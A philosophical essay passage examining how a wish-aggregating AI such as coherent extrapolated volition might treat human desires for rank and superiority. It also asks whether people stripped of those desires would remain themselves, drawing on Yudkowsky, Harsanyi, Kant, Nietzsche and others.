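Rivals might also agree to limit how much the losers can lose. Vera can want to be the richest and also want to keep her medical care if she isn't. However, the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates would know who they are, unlike the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. If Vera were certain to win, she would have no selfish reason to protect the losers, and her support for the limit would depend on whether she cared about them.

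### Leaving the ranking alone

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the AI should ignore areas where people's wishes don't cohere. If nearly everyone wants a machine not to kill them but they disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. If the AI finds no agreement on anything, its designers have probably chosen a bad way to extrapolate.

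One commenter in an online discussion expected an AI with this policy to give everyone better health, tastier food, a house and the option of not dying, but little else, because people wouldn't agree on much more. That would be an enormous improvement, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone's desire for superiority.

An AI can safely ignore disagreements about pizza because each person can choose her own topping. But if it ignores disagreements about status, people will still be ranked by something, such as inheritance, talent or the power to keep rivals out. Imagine a country with a hereditary aristocracy that 90 percent of people want to abolish and 10 percent passionately want to keep. If the minority's opposition is strong enough to prevent coherence, the AI will do nothing and the aristocrats will keep their rank. If the country had no aristocracy and people had the same wishes, doing nothing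 would instead give the majority what it wanted, so the outcome depends on the country's history.

Yudkowsky noticed a related problem within two days of writing the 2004 essay. If the AI had to compromise between everyone's wishes before it could change its own starting rules, people might be stuck with the programmers' first attempt, because a rule requiring compromise is very hard to remove when removing it also takes a compromise. He therefore reclassified the rules about coherence from a necessary part of the starting procedure to guesses about what would make a nice world to live in. He added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. The essay was not a finished design, although the later Arbital entry keeps the idea that the AI should act only where wishes cohere.

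Yudkowsky was worried about bad programming rather than aristocrats, but requiring agreement protects the status quo in both cases. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry imagines someone who becomes dictator of the world tomorrow and wants to be fair. He could divide all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could reasonably object to either.

A defender of CEV can answer that if the AI does nothing about rank, people are still free to change rankings through politics, as they are now. But the AI's other actions would change rankings anyway. If it cured every disease, surgeons would lose much of their standing, and if it made everyone beautiful, fashion models would lose theirs. The AI could avoid aiming at a particular ranking, but doing nothing about rank wouldn't preserve the present one.

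Arbital also suggests a way to handle conflicts that can't be avoided. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, you should bring one that both like, or perhaps toss a coin if there isn't one. A lottery for high rank would at least give everybody the same chance, whatever power they had before. People already at the top would still complain that they could lose their places, while everyone else could only gain. People disagree about whether the AI should listen to that complaint.

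### When one person cares more about rank

A procedure could also take into account how much each person cares about rank. Suppose three people are ranked, and the first gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Each person's satisfaction is her points multiplied by the weight she gives to rank. Vera's weight is 5, while Tom and Idris each have a weight of 1.

The three share 3 points, so if Vera has *r* points, the other two have 3 − *r* between them. Their total satisfaction is

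5*r* + (3 − *r*) = 3 + 4*r*

which is 11 if Vera comes first, 7 if she comes second and 3 if she comes last. The order of Tom and Idris makes no difference. If all three had the same weight *w*, the total would be 3*w* in every order, so no reordering could increase it.

Unequal weights allow trades that benefit everyone. Suppose Tom is first, Idris is second and Vera is last. If Vera moves to the top, she gains 10 units, while Tom and Idris each drop one place and lose 1. In return, she could do each of them a favour that lowers her total by 3 units and raises his by 3. She would end up 4 units better off, and Tom and Idris would each end up 2 units better off. If her weight were also 1, she would gain only 2 units from the move and the others would lose 2 between them, so such favours could not make all three better off.

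Arbital mentions a model in which people could make trades of this kind by bargaining as if in a parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it for someone who is unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets delegates with limited influence, which they can use on the questions they care about most. If the delegates represented people instead of theories, Vera's delegates could give way on other questions in return for a high rank for her. Arbital suggests that a small group of vegans could protect animals this way, since most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals.

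We have to compare Vera's satisfaction with Tom's to say that the total is 11 in one order and 3 in another. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, suggests asking whether you would rather be in Vera's position with her attitudes or in Tom's position with his. He admits our own attitudes will bias the answer, but thinks different people's answers will usually be close enough to be useful. A voluntary trade doesn't need this comparison, because Tom only has to decide whether Vera's favour is worth more to him than his place.

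People can't buy every kind of rank. If Vera wants to be richer than Tom, paying him makes that harder. If she wants to win a race, paying the other runners to slow down won't give her what she wants. Prestige is deference that people give freely, so she can't buy it either, though she might buy a job title or a seat at the head of the table.

A procedure that maximized total satisfaction would put Vera first without making her pay anyone. Tom and Idris could fairly ask why they should rank below her just because her desire to rank above others is the strongest. They would also have a reason to become more obsessed with rank.

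### Goetz's argument

Phil Goetz, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, argued that desires like Vera's make human values nearly impossible to reconcile. He imagined one AI that serves people who want things for what they are, and another that serves people who want others to think them better than everyone else. The first AI's job is difficult, but the second's is impossible, because raising one person's status generally lowers someone else's. The two AIs would also take society in completely different directions. Goetz concluded that reconciling all human values is not much easier than reconciling the values of every possible kind of mind.

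Goetz took his examples from the memoirs of Hollywood celebrities, and other forum members objected that such people may care unusually much about status. But the argument requires only that some people want status for its own sake. Goetz also anticipated the reply that these people really want something else that status helps them get. He answered that some of them choose to enjoy more status over using it to get something else. He asked how an AI that could treat this desire as a mistake and correct it would tell which desires it was not allowed to correct.

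Yudkowsky's first step partly answers this question by leaving the choice to the person who has the desire. If Nadia wants the AI to ignore her wish to be above her colleagues, ignoring it doesn't overrule her. But if she fully understands the wish and wants to keep it, Goetz is right that an AI that removed it would not be giving her what she wants.

His larger conclusion goes too far. People who want to outrank each other can't all succeed, but they also want health, friends and interesting work, and most differ in how much they care about rank. One commenter replied that an AI could at least divide all resources equally, use each share as its owner wanted, and let people trade. Anyone who cared about something besides rank could use the extra resources, so Tom and Vera might both be far better off than they are now, even though neither would be above the other.

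Yudkowsky considers an AI that serves each person's wishes separately, but rejects it as a starting point. People who decide together could choose that arrangement later. If they started with separate shares, nobody could change the rules for how the shares interact, and any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

Another commenter on Goetz's argument thought people would have to compromise once they understood that not everyone can have high status. But he thought building such an AI might require the cooperation of powerful people, who would lose status if it treated everyone equally. He suggested that the AI could give everyone as much as possible of the goods that don't depend on rank, while preserving the existing order for those that do.

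This might win over people who could otherwise block the project, but it would be bad for everyone who doesn't want to be below others. A dictator would stay above his subjects only because he was in power when the AI started. The bribe might also be unnecessary. One critic argued that the powerful would gain far more from such a future than they would lose in status, since middle-class people today probably live better than a king did in 4000 BC. Someone else's "wild guess" was that 75 percent of people would still rather have been the king.

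### Deciding which desires count

In a 1977 article, Harsanyi left desires based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the calculation of social welfare. He thought that a person who wishes others ill still belongs to the moral community, but that his hostile desires should not count.

In the later paper, Harsanyi excludes all external preferences, which are preferences about other people's lives rather than one's own. This rules out kind wishes as well as cruel ones. One reason is that popular people would otherwise count for more. If Tom and Idris both need the same flat and ten of Tom's friends want him to have it, counting the friends' wishes would in effect count Tom's need eleven times.

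The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, replying to Harsanyi, agrees that society should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, when it makes their preferences differ from their own welfare. On this view, society should count the enjoyment Vera gets from being above Tom, but ignore her wish to push him down if fulfilling it would make her less happy.

It isn't clear whether Harsanyi's rule excludes superiority desires. Vera's wish to be richer than Tom is partly about her own life and partly about his. We could try to count only the part about her own life. If she has $50,000 and Tom has $60,000, we would give weight to her wish to reach $70,000 but none to her wish for him to drop to $40,000. But if she reaches $70,000, Tom loses his lead, and it would be unfair to count her pleasure in overtaking him and ignore his disappointment. If we count neither, we treat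 both as if they cared only about the money itself. This removes the conflict, but it ignores the desire to be richer than the other, which both may still have after reflection.

Excluding every desire that involves other people's positions from the calculation of welfare would also remove parity desires, such as a servant's wish not to stand below her master. If Kolodny is right that people have a complaint against being made someone's inferior, we would then have to protect the servant through a separate principle of justice.

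Harsanyi holds that a person's own informed preferences determine what is good for her, but that moral norms, which he derives from utilitarian theory, determine what counts towards social welfare. He thinks it would be wrong to make her live by our values instead of her own. Even for a drug addict, if he decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, that judgement expresses his real preference, even if he keeps giving in to his craving. Nadia would therefore be the judge of whether high rank is good for her, but she wouldn't get to decide whether envy counts towards social welfare.

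Yudkowsky refuses to give programmers a similar power to exclude desires in advance. He objects to extrapolating people's compassion without their hatred because the judgement that compassion is good and hatred is bad comes from human minds, so the AI will already take it into account when it works out what kind of people they wish to be. He accepts that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after reflection, they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He still wouldn't write a list of rights into the starting procedure, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. He is willing to have a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the result and stop the AI but not change its plans.

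Arbital describes a more active safeguard. The AI would work out what everyone would want, and then what the people who contributed to building it would want. The contributors' extrapolated selves could reject the first result only if they found it too horrible to accept. In that case, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had unchecked power. The reasoning is that people who think it is all right to disregard others can't consistently complain when others disregard that part of them.

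This filter would probably remove a wish to make Tom a servant against his will but keep a wish to beat him in a fair contest, so it seems better suited to handling desires for dominance than desires for prestige. However, it gives the people who built the AI a power that nobody else has.

Respecting people's desires for rank can lead to the same policy as ignoring them. In *Paternalism against Veblen* (2018), the economists Thomas Aronsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman compared the income taxes that two governments would choose. One respects people's concern for how their consumption compares with others', while the other gives it no weight. The two governments often choose very similar tax rules, and in several cases identical ones.

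Suppose an extra dollar of earnings gives Tom 60 cents' worth of things he wants for themselves and 30 cents' worth of satisfaction from moving up in rank, but he gives up 80 cents' worth of leisure to earn it. He will choose to earn it, because 90 cents is more than 80. A government that respects his concern for rank will also count the 30 cents' worth of satisfaction that other people lose when he moves ahead of them. That leaves a benefit of 60 cents, which is less than the value of the leisure he gives up. A government that ignores rank also counts only the 60 cents. Both governments therefore have reason to tax his earnings to discourage the extra work.

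The example works because Tom's gain in rank exactly equals everyone else's loss. In the earlier example, Vera cared about rank five times as much as Tom and Idris did, so a government that respected their desires would see a benefit in letting her move ahead of them, while one that ignored rank would not. Whether a government respects or ignores such desires therefore matters most when people care about rank to very different degrees.

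### Bargaining with people who want others to lose

If people settle conflicts by bargaining, the result depends on what each can expect if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version of the parliamentary model, this baseline is that a participant chosen at random becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg objected that this gives enormous power to anyone who genuinely wants others to suffer. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was reason enough not to use this baseline.

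His example supposes that 1 percent of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let an ordinary person's life in heaven be worth 1 unit, so that hell is worth −100 and nothing at all is worth 0. If the participants fail to agree and pick a dictator at random, an ordinary person can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

on average, assuming that every other dictator would create heaven. This is slightly worse than nothing. Ordinary people would therefore do better to let the 1 percent use all the resources as they liked, in return for a promise not to harm anyone. The 1 percent could take the whole future just because they had such terrible wishes, and they wouldn't have to bluff.

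Most people who want high rank would be much less dangerous. Suppose 1 percent of people would, as dictators, put themselves on top but leave everyone else with comfortable lives worth 0.8 units. An ordinary person could then expect 0.998 units without an agreement. More generally, if a share *p* of people would leave others with lives worth *x*, an ordinary person would give up at most

*p*(1 − *x*)

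to avoid the lottery. That comes to 1.01 units in the example of hell, which is more than heaven is worth, but only 0.002 units here. Superiority desires are also far more common than a wish to create hell. If half of all people would be dictators of the milder kind, the others would give up as much as 0.1 units, or a tenth of what heaven is worth to them.

The size of the threat also depends on exactly what people who desire superiority want. If Vera just wants to be the richest, she can have $100,000 and let Tom have $99,000. If she wants to be as far above him as possible, making him poorer also helps her, and once she has all the wealth she can get, it is the only way left to widen the gap. As a dictator she might leave him almost nothing, even if she had no ill will towards him. Cederborg's objection therefore applies to a wish for the widest possible gap almost as much as to malice,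 and it also applies to a wish for power over people who don't want to obey.

A different baseline would remove most of this threat. If everyone got an equal share of resources and no power over anyone else when they failed to agree, Vera would have to offer Tom something he wanted in exchange for a higher place. A malicious person would have to persuade his victims to accept harm, and few would. Tom would have no reason to give either of them anything to leave him alone.

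Vera could rightly object that equal shares aren't neutral, because they give people with parity desires what they want at the start and make her give something up to change it. But no baseline is neutral, because each has to rank people somehow, even if it ranks them equally. Using the present distribution would favour whoever is already ahead, and choosing a dictator at random would favour whoever is most willing to hurt others.

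## Whether people without the desire for rank would still be themselves

If nobody wanted to outrank anyone, a procedure for combining people's wishes would have no conflicts over rank to settle. Someone with enough control over human minds might therefore be tempted to remove the desire. Many people would object that removing it would distort the people the procedure was supposed to help.

People who lost the desire for rank would in one sense still be the same people. If Nadia woke up tomorrow with no wish to earn more than her partners, she would still have her memories, her job and her debts. People lose desires all the time, and a man who loses interest in football is still the same person. The objection has to be that some desires matter so much to a person that she would have little reason to want a life without them. Whether the desire for rank matters that much depends on how much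 of it she would lose and what else she would lose with it.

### Deleting, weakening and declining to help

If someone deleted Nadia's desire for rank, she would no longer care where she stood. If someone only weakened it, she would still like to come first but would give up less for it. A government or an AI could also leave her desire alone but decline to help anyone satisfy a desire for rank. She could then still try to outdo her partners by her own efforts.

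Suppose that by working through a weekend, Nadia loses rest worth 6 units to her and gains 4 units of satisfaction from getting ahead. She would work even on a dull project worth only 3 units to her in itself, because 3 + 4 is more than 6. If her desire for rank were halved, she would turn down the dull project, because 3 + 2 is less than 6, but she would still work on an interesting one worth 5 units, because 5 + 2 is more than 6. If the desire were deleted, she would turn down the interesting project too, because 5 is less than 6. Deleting the desire can therefore make her give up some of the work she loves, while weakening it might make her give up only the work she does mainly to get ahead. Declining to help her would not change her choice about either project, unless she had been counting on the help.

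Deletion is also harder to undo. Once Nadia stops caring about rank, she has little reason to want the desire back, unless she misses something it brought her. Her contentment would be poor evidence that the change was good for her, because she might also have approved if someone had doubled her desire instead.

### What depends on wanting to be ahead

Most ambitions can be fulfilled without outranking anyone. A researcher who wants to cure a disease gets what she wants even if a rival finds the cure, though she may be sorry not to get the credit. But rivalry often motivates people to pursue such ambitions. Friedrich Nietzsche, in *Homer's Contest*, an essay from 1872, recalls that the young Athenian Themistocles lay awake thinking of the honours Miltiades had won, and developed his political genius in a long rivalry with Aristides. Wanting to become champion requires wanting to be better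 than others. Other ambitions don't require this, but some people might not get far with them if they had nobody to beat.

Pride in an achievement often depends on knowing that most people couldn't have done it, but this comparison doesn't require a wish to be above anyone. A climber can learn how hard a route is from the fact that nobody has managed it. She can be proud of climbing it and still hope that her friends will climb it next week. If her pride disappears when they do, she was proud of being ahead of them. Deleting her desire for rank would remove that pride, but she could still be proud of doing something difficult as long as she could tell what was difficult.

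The desire to be a lover's first choice is harder to separate from the desire for superiority. Many people would not be content with a partner who loved them deeply but loved someone else just as much. Yet they don't usually need their partner to think them better than everyone else. A woman whose husband told her she had scored highest among the alternatives might wonder what he would do if someone scored higher. She wants him to prefer her without her having to keep outscoring others. A deletion that removed every desire to come before others would also remove this one, which does little harm, so anyone planning a deletion would have to specify exactly which desires to remove.

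The wish to be remembered is only sometimes a wish to displace someone. A grandmother who hopes her family will tell stories about her wants them to value her, and they can remember their other grandmother too. Nietzsche thought the ancient Greeks wanted more than this. In his view, the poet Xenophanes attacked Homer, who was long dead, out of an immense desire to take his place and inherit his fame. Schoolchildren have time to learn only a few poets, so wanting that kind of fame means wanting to displace one of them.

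### Rivalry as a source of culture

The older argument against removing the desire for rank is about what humanity would lose. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant argued that people have an "unsocial sociability", meaning that they want company but also want everything to go their own way. Each person expects others to oppose him, because he knows he is inclined to oppose them. Their opposition overcomes his laziness, and vanity, greed and love of power drive him to seek a rank among people he can neither tolerate nor leave. Kant thanked Nature for "heartless competitive vanity" because he thought that without such unattractive qualities, people would have lived like shepherds in an idyll, as good-natured as their sheep, and their talents would have stayed hidden.

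Kant thought rivalry did the most good under laws that stop each person's freedom from destroying everyone else's. He compared citizens to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because their neighbours take the light, while a tree alone grows crooked. The comparison fits competition for scarce goods better than a desire for rank, since a tree needs light and gains nothing else from being taller than its neighbours. People who competed for jobs or houses without caring about rank for its own sake might also develop their talents.

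Kant's argument also concerns the species more than the person. He remarked that Nature seems not to have cared whether people live well, only that they work their way upward. Nadia could accept that vanity helped to build civilization and still want to be rid of her own. Even if the arts and sciences needed vanity to begin, they may not need it now that people can take them up out of interest. But Kant was not sure that progress would continue on its own. He warned that even under a lasting peace between states, humanity's vitality might "fall asleep".

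Nietzsche thought the Greeks understood rivalry better than modern people do. The poet Hesiod had described two goddesses of strife, one who brings war and another who makes potters envy potters and makes an idle man plough his field when he sees a rich neighbour. According to Nietzsche, the Greeks regarded the envy inspired by the second goddess as a gift. He claimed that much of what is artistically important in Plato's dialogues came from Plato's wish to beat the orators and dramatists of his day.

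One can defend rivalry in this way without defending permanent dominance. The people of Ephesus banished Hermodorus on the ground that nobody among them should be the best. Nietzsche took this to show the original purpose of ostracism, the Greek practice of exiling a leading citizen. A permanent winner would have ended the contest, so the city removed him to let the contest start again.

He also thought that Greeks without a contest fell back into cruelty. His example was Miltiades, who had no rival in Athens after he defeated the Persians at Marathon. Miltiades then misused the state's money to take revenge on a personal enemy, and died in disgrace. One general's downfall is weak evidence for a claim about a whole culture. Miltiades was also still ambitious, so we can learn little from him about people who have stopped wanting to win. His story better illustrates the danger of leaving competitive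 people with nobody to compete against. A government that declined to help anyone win would avoid that danger only if it still let people compete.

### Whether an altered self has authority

Suppose a fully informed Nadia would have no desire for rank and would want the actual Nadia to lose hers. In a 1995 article, the philosopher Connie Rosati questioned why the actual person should care what such an adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, gives the example of a woman who hates chocolate. She doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. Likewise, Nadia may say that an adviser with no desire for rank isn't really her.

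Rosati's second argument is that no adviser could compare the two lives fairly. Choosing between a competitive life and an uncompetitive one changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. An adviser can fully appreciate the competitive life only if she feels how much a victory matters, and the uncompetitive life only if she feels that it doesn't. Someone who could do both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer either life.

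Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. People sometimes live both lives in turn. A woman who was fiercely competitive at 25 and has lost interest by 60 can compare them, though she may have forgotten how good it felt to win. Norlin also suggests that an account of a person's good could require only as much information as she can take in, which would keep the adviser more like her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her existing motives. If Nadia already admires people who don't care about rank, an adviser without the desire reflects a motive she already has.

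Rosati herself was unsure how much her first argument showed. Shemmer (2011) reports in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that Rosati allowed that the adviser need not be the same person, in the ordinary sense, as the one being advised, provided that the advice addresses the concerns that led that person to seek a wider view. If Nadia wants to know whether she is losing friends because of her ambition, she has reason to listen to an adviser who knows, but much less reason to listen to one who has merely stopped enjoying success.

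In Shemmer's example, a fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual self to convert. Shemmer argues that advice must be something the adviser could justify, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone she reasonably trusts. An adviser who lost the desire for rank after learning that victories never satisfied her can explain that to Nadia, but one whose desire just faded during a thousand years of imagined thinking can tell her only that it faded.

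### Desires people would rather not have

The case for removing the desire for rank is strongest when the person herself wants it gone. Harry Frankfurt, whose account of desires about desires supports siding with a person's ideals, contrasted two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to quit to prevail over his craving. The other is delighted to be addicted and wants to stay that way. If Nadia sees her desire for rank as the first addict sees his craving, removing it would make her more like the person she wants to be.

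Frankfurt's account doesn't require deleting the desire for rank, though, because it mainly concerns which desire moves a person to act. He imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving, in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. A novelist might similarly want to keep enough rivalry to write about it without letting it control what she does, so weakening the desire would be better for her than deleting it. Frankfurt also described people who never ask which of their desires should move them to act, and someone who has never thought about whether he wants to desire rank has given nobody a reason to change him.

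Yudkowsky calls what people are "human" and what they wish they were "humane", and he wants coherent extrapolated volition to reflect both. This favours changing people who are ashamed of their rivalry, but not people who are happy with theirs. Among the ways reflection might bring people's wishes closer together, he lists some impulses playing a smaller part in the people we wished we were, which is more like weakening a desire than deleting it.

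He also warns against removing too much. He once favoured ruling out every effect that people have on others without their consent, but came to think that this would destroy a good deal of human nature, some of it worth keeping. He values naughtiness and "juvenile mischief", among other things. His advice to people living after the arrival of very powerful AI is "Take it sloooow". The warning seems to apply to rank, though he isn't discussing it there, because people seldom consent to being overtaken.

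### When a whole population gives up rivalry

People who could redesign their own desires would also have to live among others who had redesigned theirs differently. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that any society could stay free of competition, however advanced its technology. Evolution requires only different rates of reproduction and inherited traits that affect those rates. If one AI system can copy itself and fix the design of its descendants, and they multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially. Even beings with no interest in reproducing will then have to compete with them for land and energy, which are finite no matter how fast a civilization spreads, since it cannot exceed the speed of light.

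His argument bears on deleting the desire for rank, although he doesn't discuss that. Suppose that 99 percent of people delete the desire, and that the other 1 percent have 10 percent more surviving children per generation because they keep it. If children always inherit their parents' desire or lack of it, the descendants of those who keep it will be the majority after 49 generations, or roughly 1,200 years, even if they never defeat the others in a fight.

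The calculation assumes that wanting rank leads to more descendants, which may be false in such a world. People who wanted many children and cared nothing for rank could spread just as fast. Schwitzgebel himself expects evolution often to reward cooperation, and suggests that beings might choose mates for their benevolence or artistic taste. So his argument supports the return of competition over resources better than it supports the return of a desire for superiority for its own sake. But people who had deleted the desire for rank might again need to keep up with their neighbours, and no longer have any taste for it. They could prevent this by limiting how fast anyone reproduces, if they could enforce the limit on everyone.

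### A sister and a rower

Ines and her sister are both novelists. When her sister's last book got bad reviews, Ines was pleased, and she has been ashamed of it ever since. She has never acted on the feeling. She praises her sister's work to editors and means what she says. Gustav gets up at five every morning to row. His closest friends are men he has spent twenty years trying to beat, and he met his wife at a regatta. He has thought about whether he would rather be less competitive, and he wouldn't.

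Deleting the desire for rank would free Ines from something she hates, though she might write less. Gustav would lose the point of his mornings and perhaps some of his friendships. Weakening the desire might be enough for Ines, but for Gustav it would be like growing old early. Declining to help either of them win would do nothing for Ines, who never wanted help and would still have the feeling. It would suit Gustav, who wants to win the race himself and would find it spoiled if a machine arranged for him to finish first.

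Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, offers a way to explain the difference by distinguishing the central concerns that make a person who she is from more peripheral ones. Rivalry is central for Gustav, but for Ines it gets in the way of a central concern, being a good sister. Noggle also points out that the facts are the same for everyone, but what makes a life go well can differ from person to person. Ines and Gustav could therefore have good reason to make opposite choices even if they knew the same facts.

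Removing the desire from everyone would therefore sacrifice Gustav, while forbidding anyone to change it would leave Ines with a feeling she has good reason to want gone. A rule against sabotaging rivals could apply to both of them, since it restricts only what they do. It seems better to let each of them decide whether to change, but that isn't perfectly fair either. Ines's shame may come only from her upbringing, so she should have time to consider whether she agrees with it. And Gustav can't keep his way of life by himself, because he would have nobody to race if the other rowers all chose to lose interest in winning.
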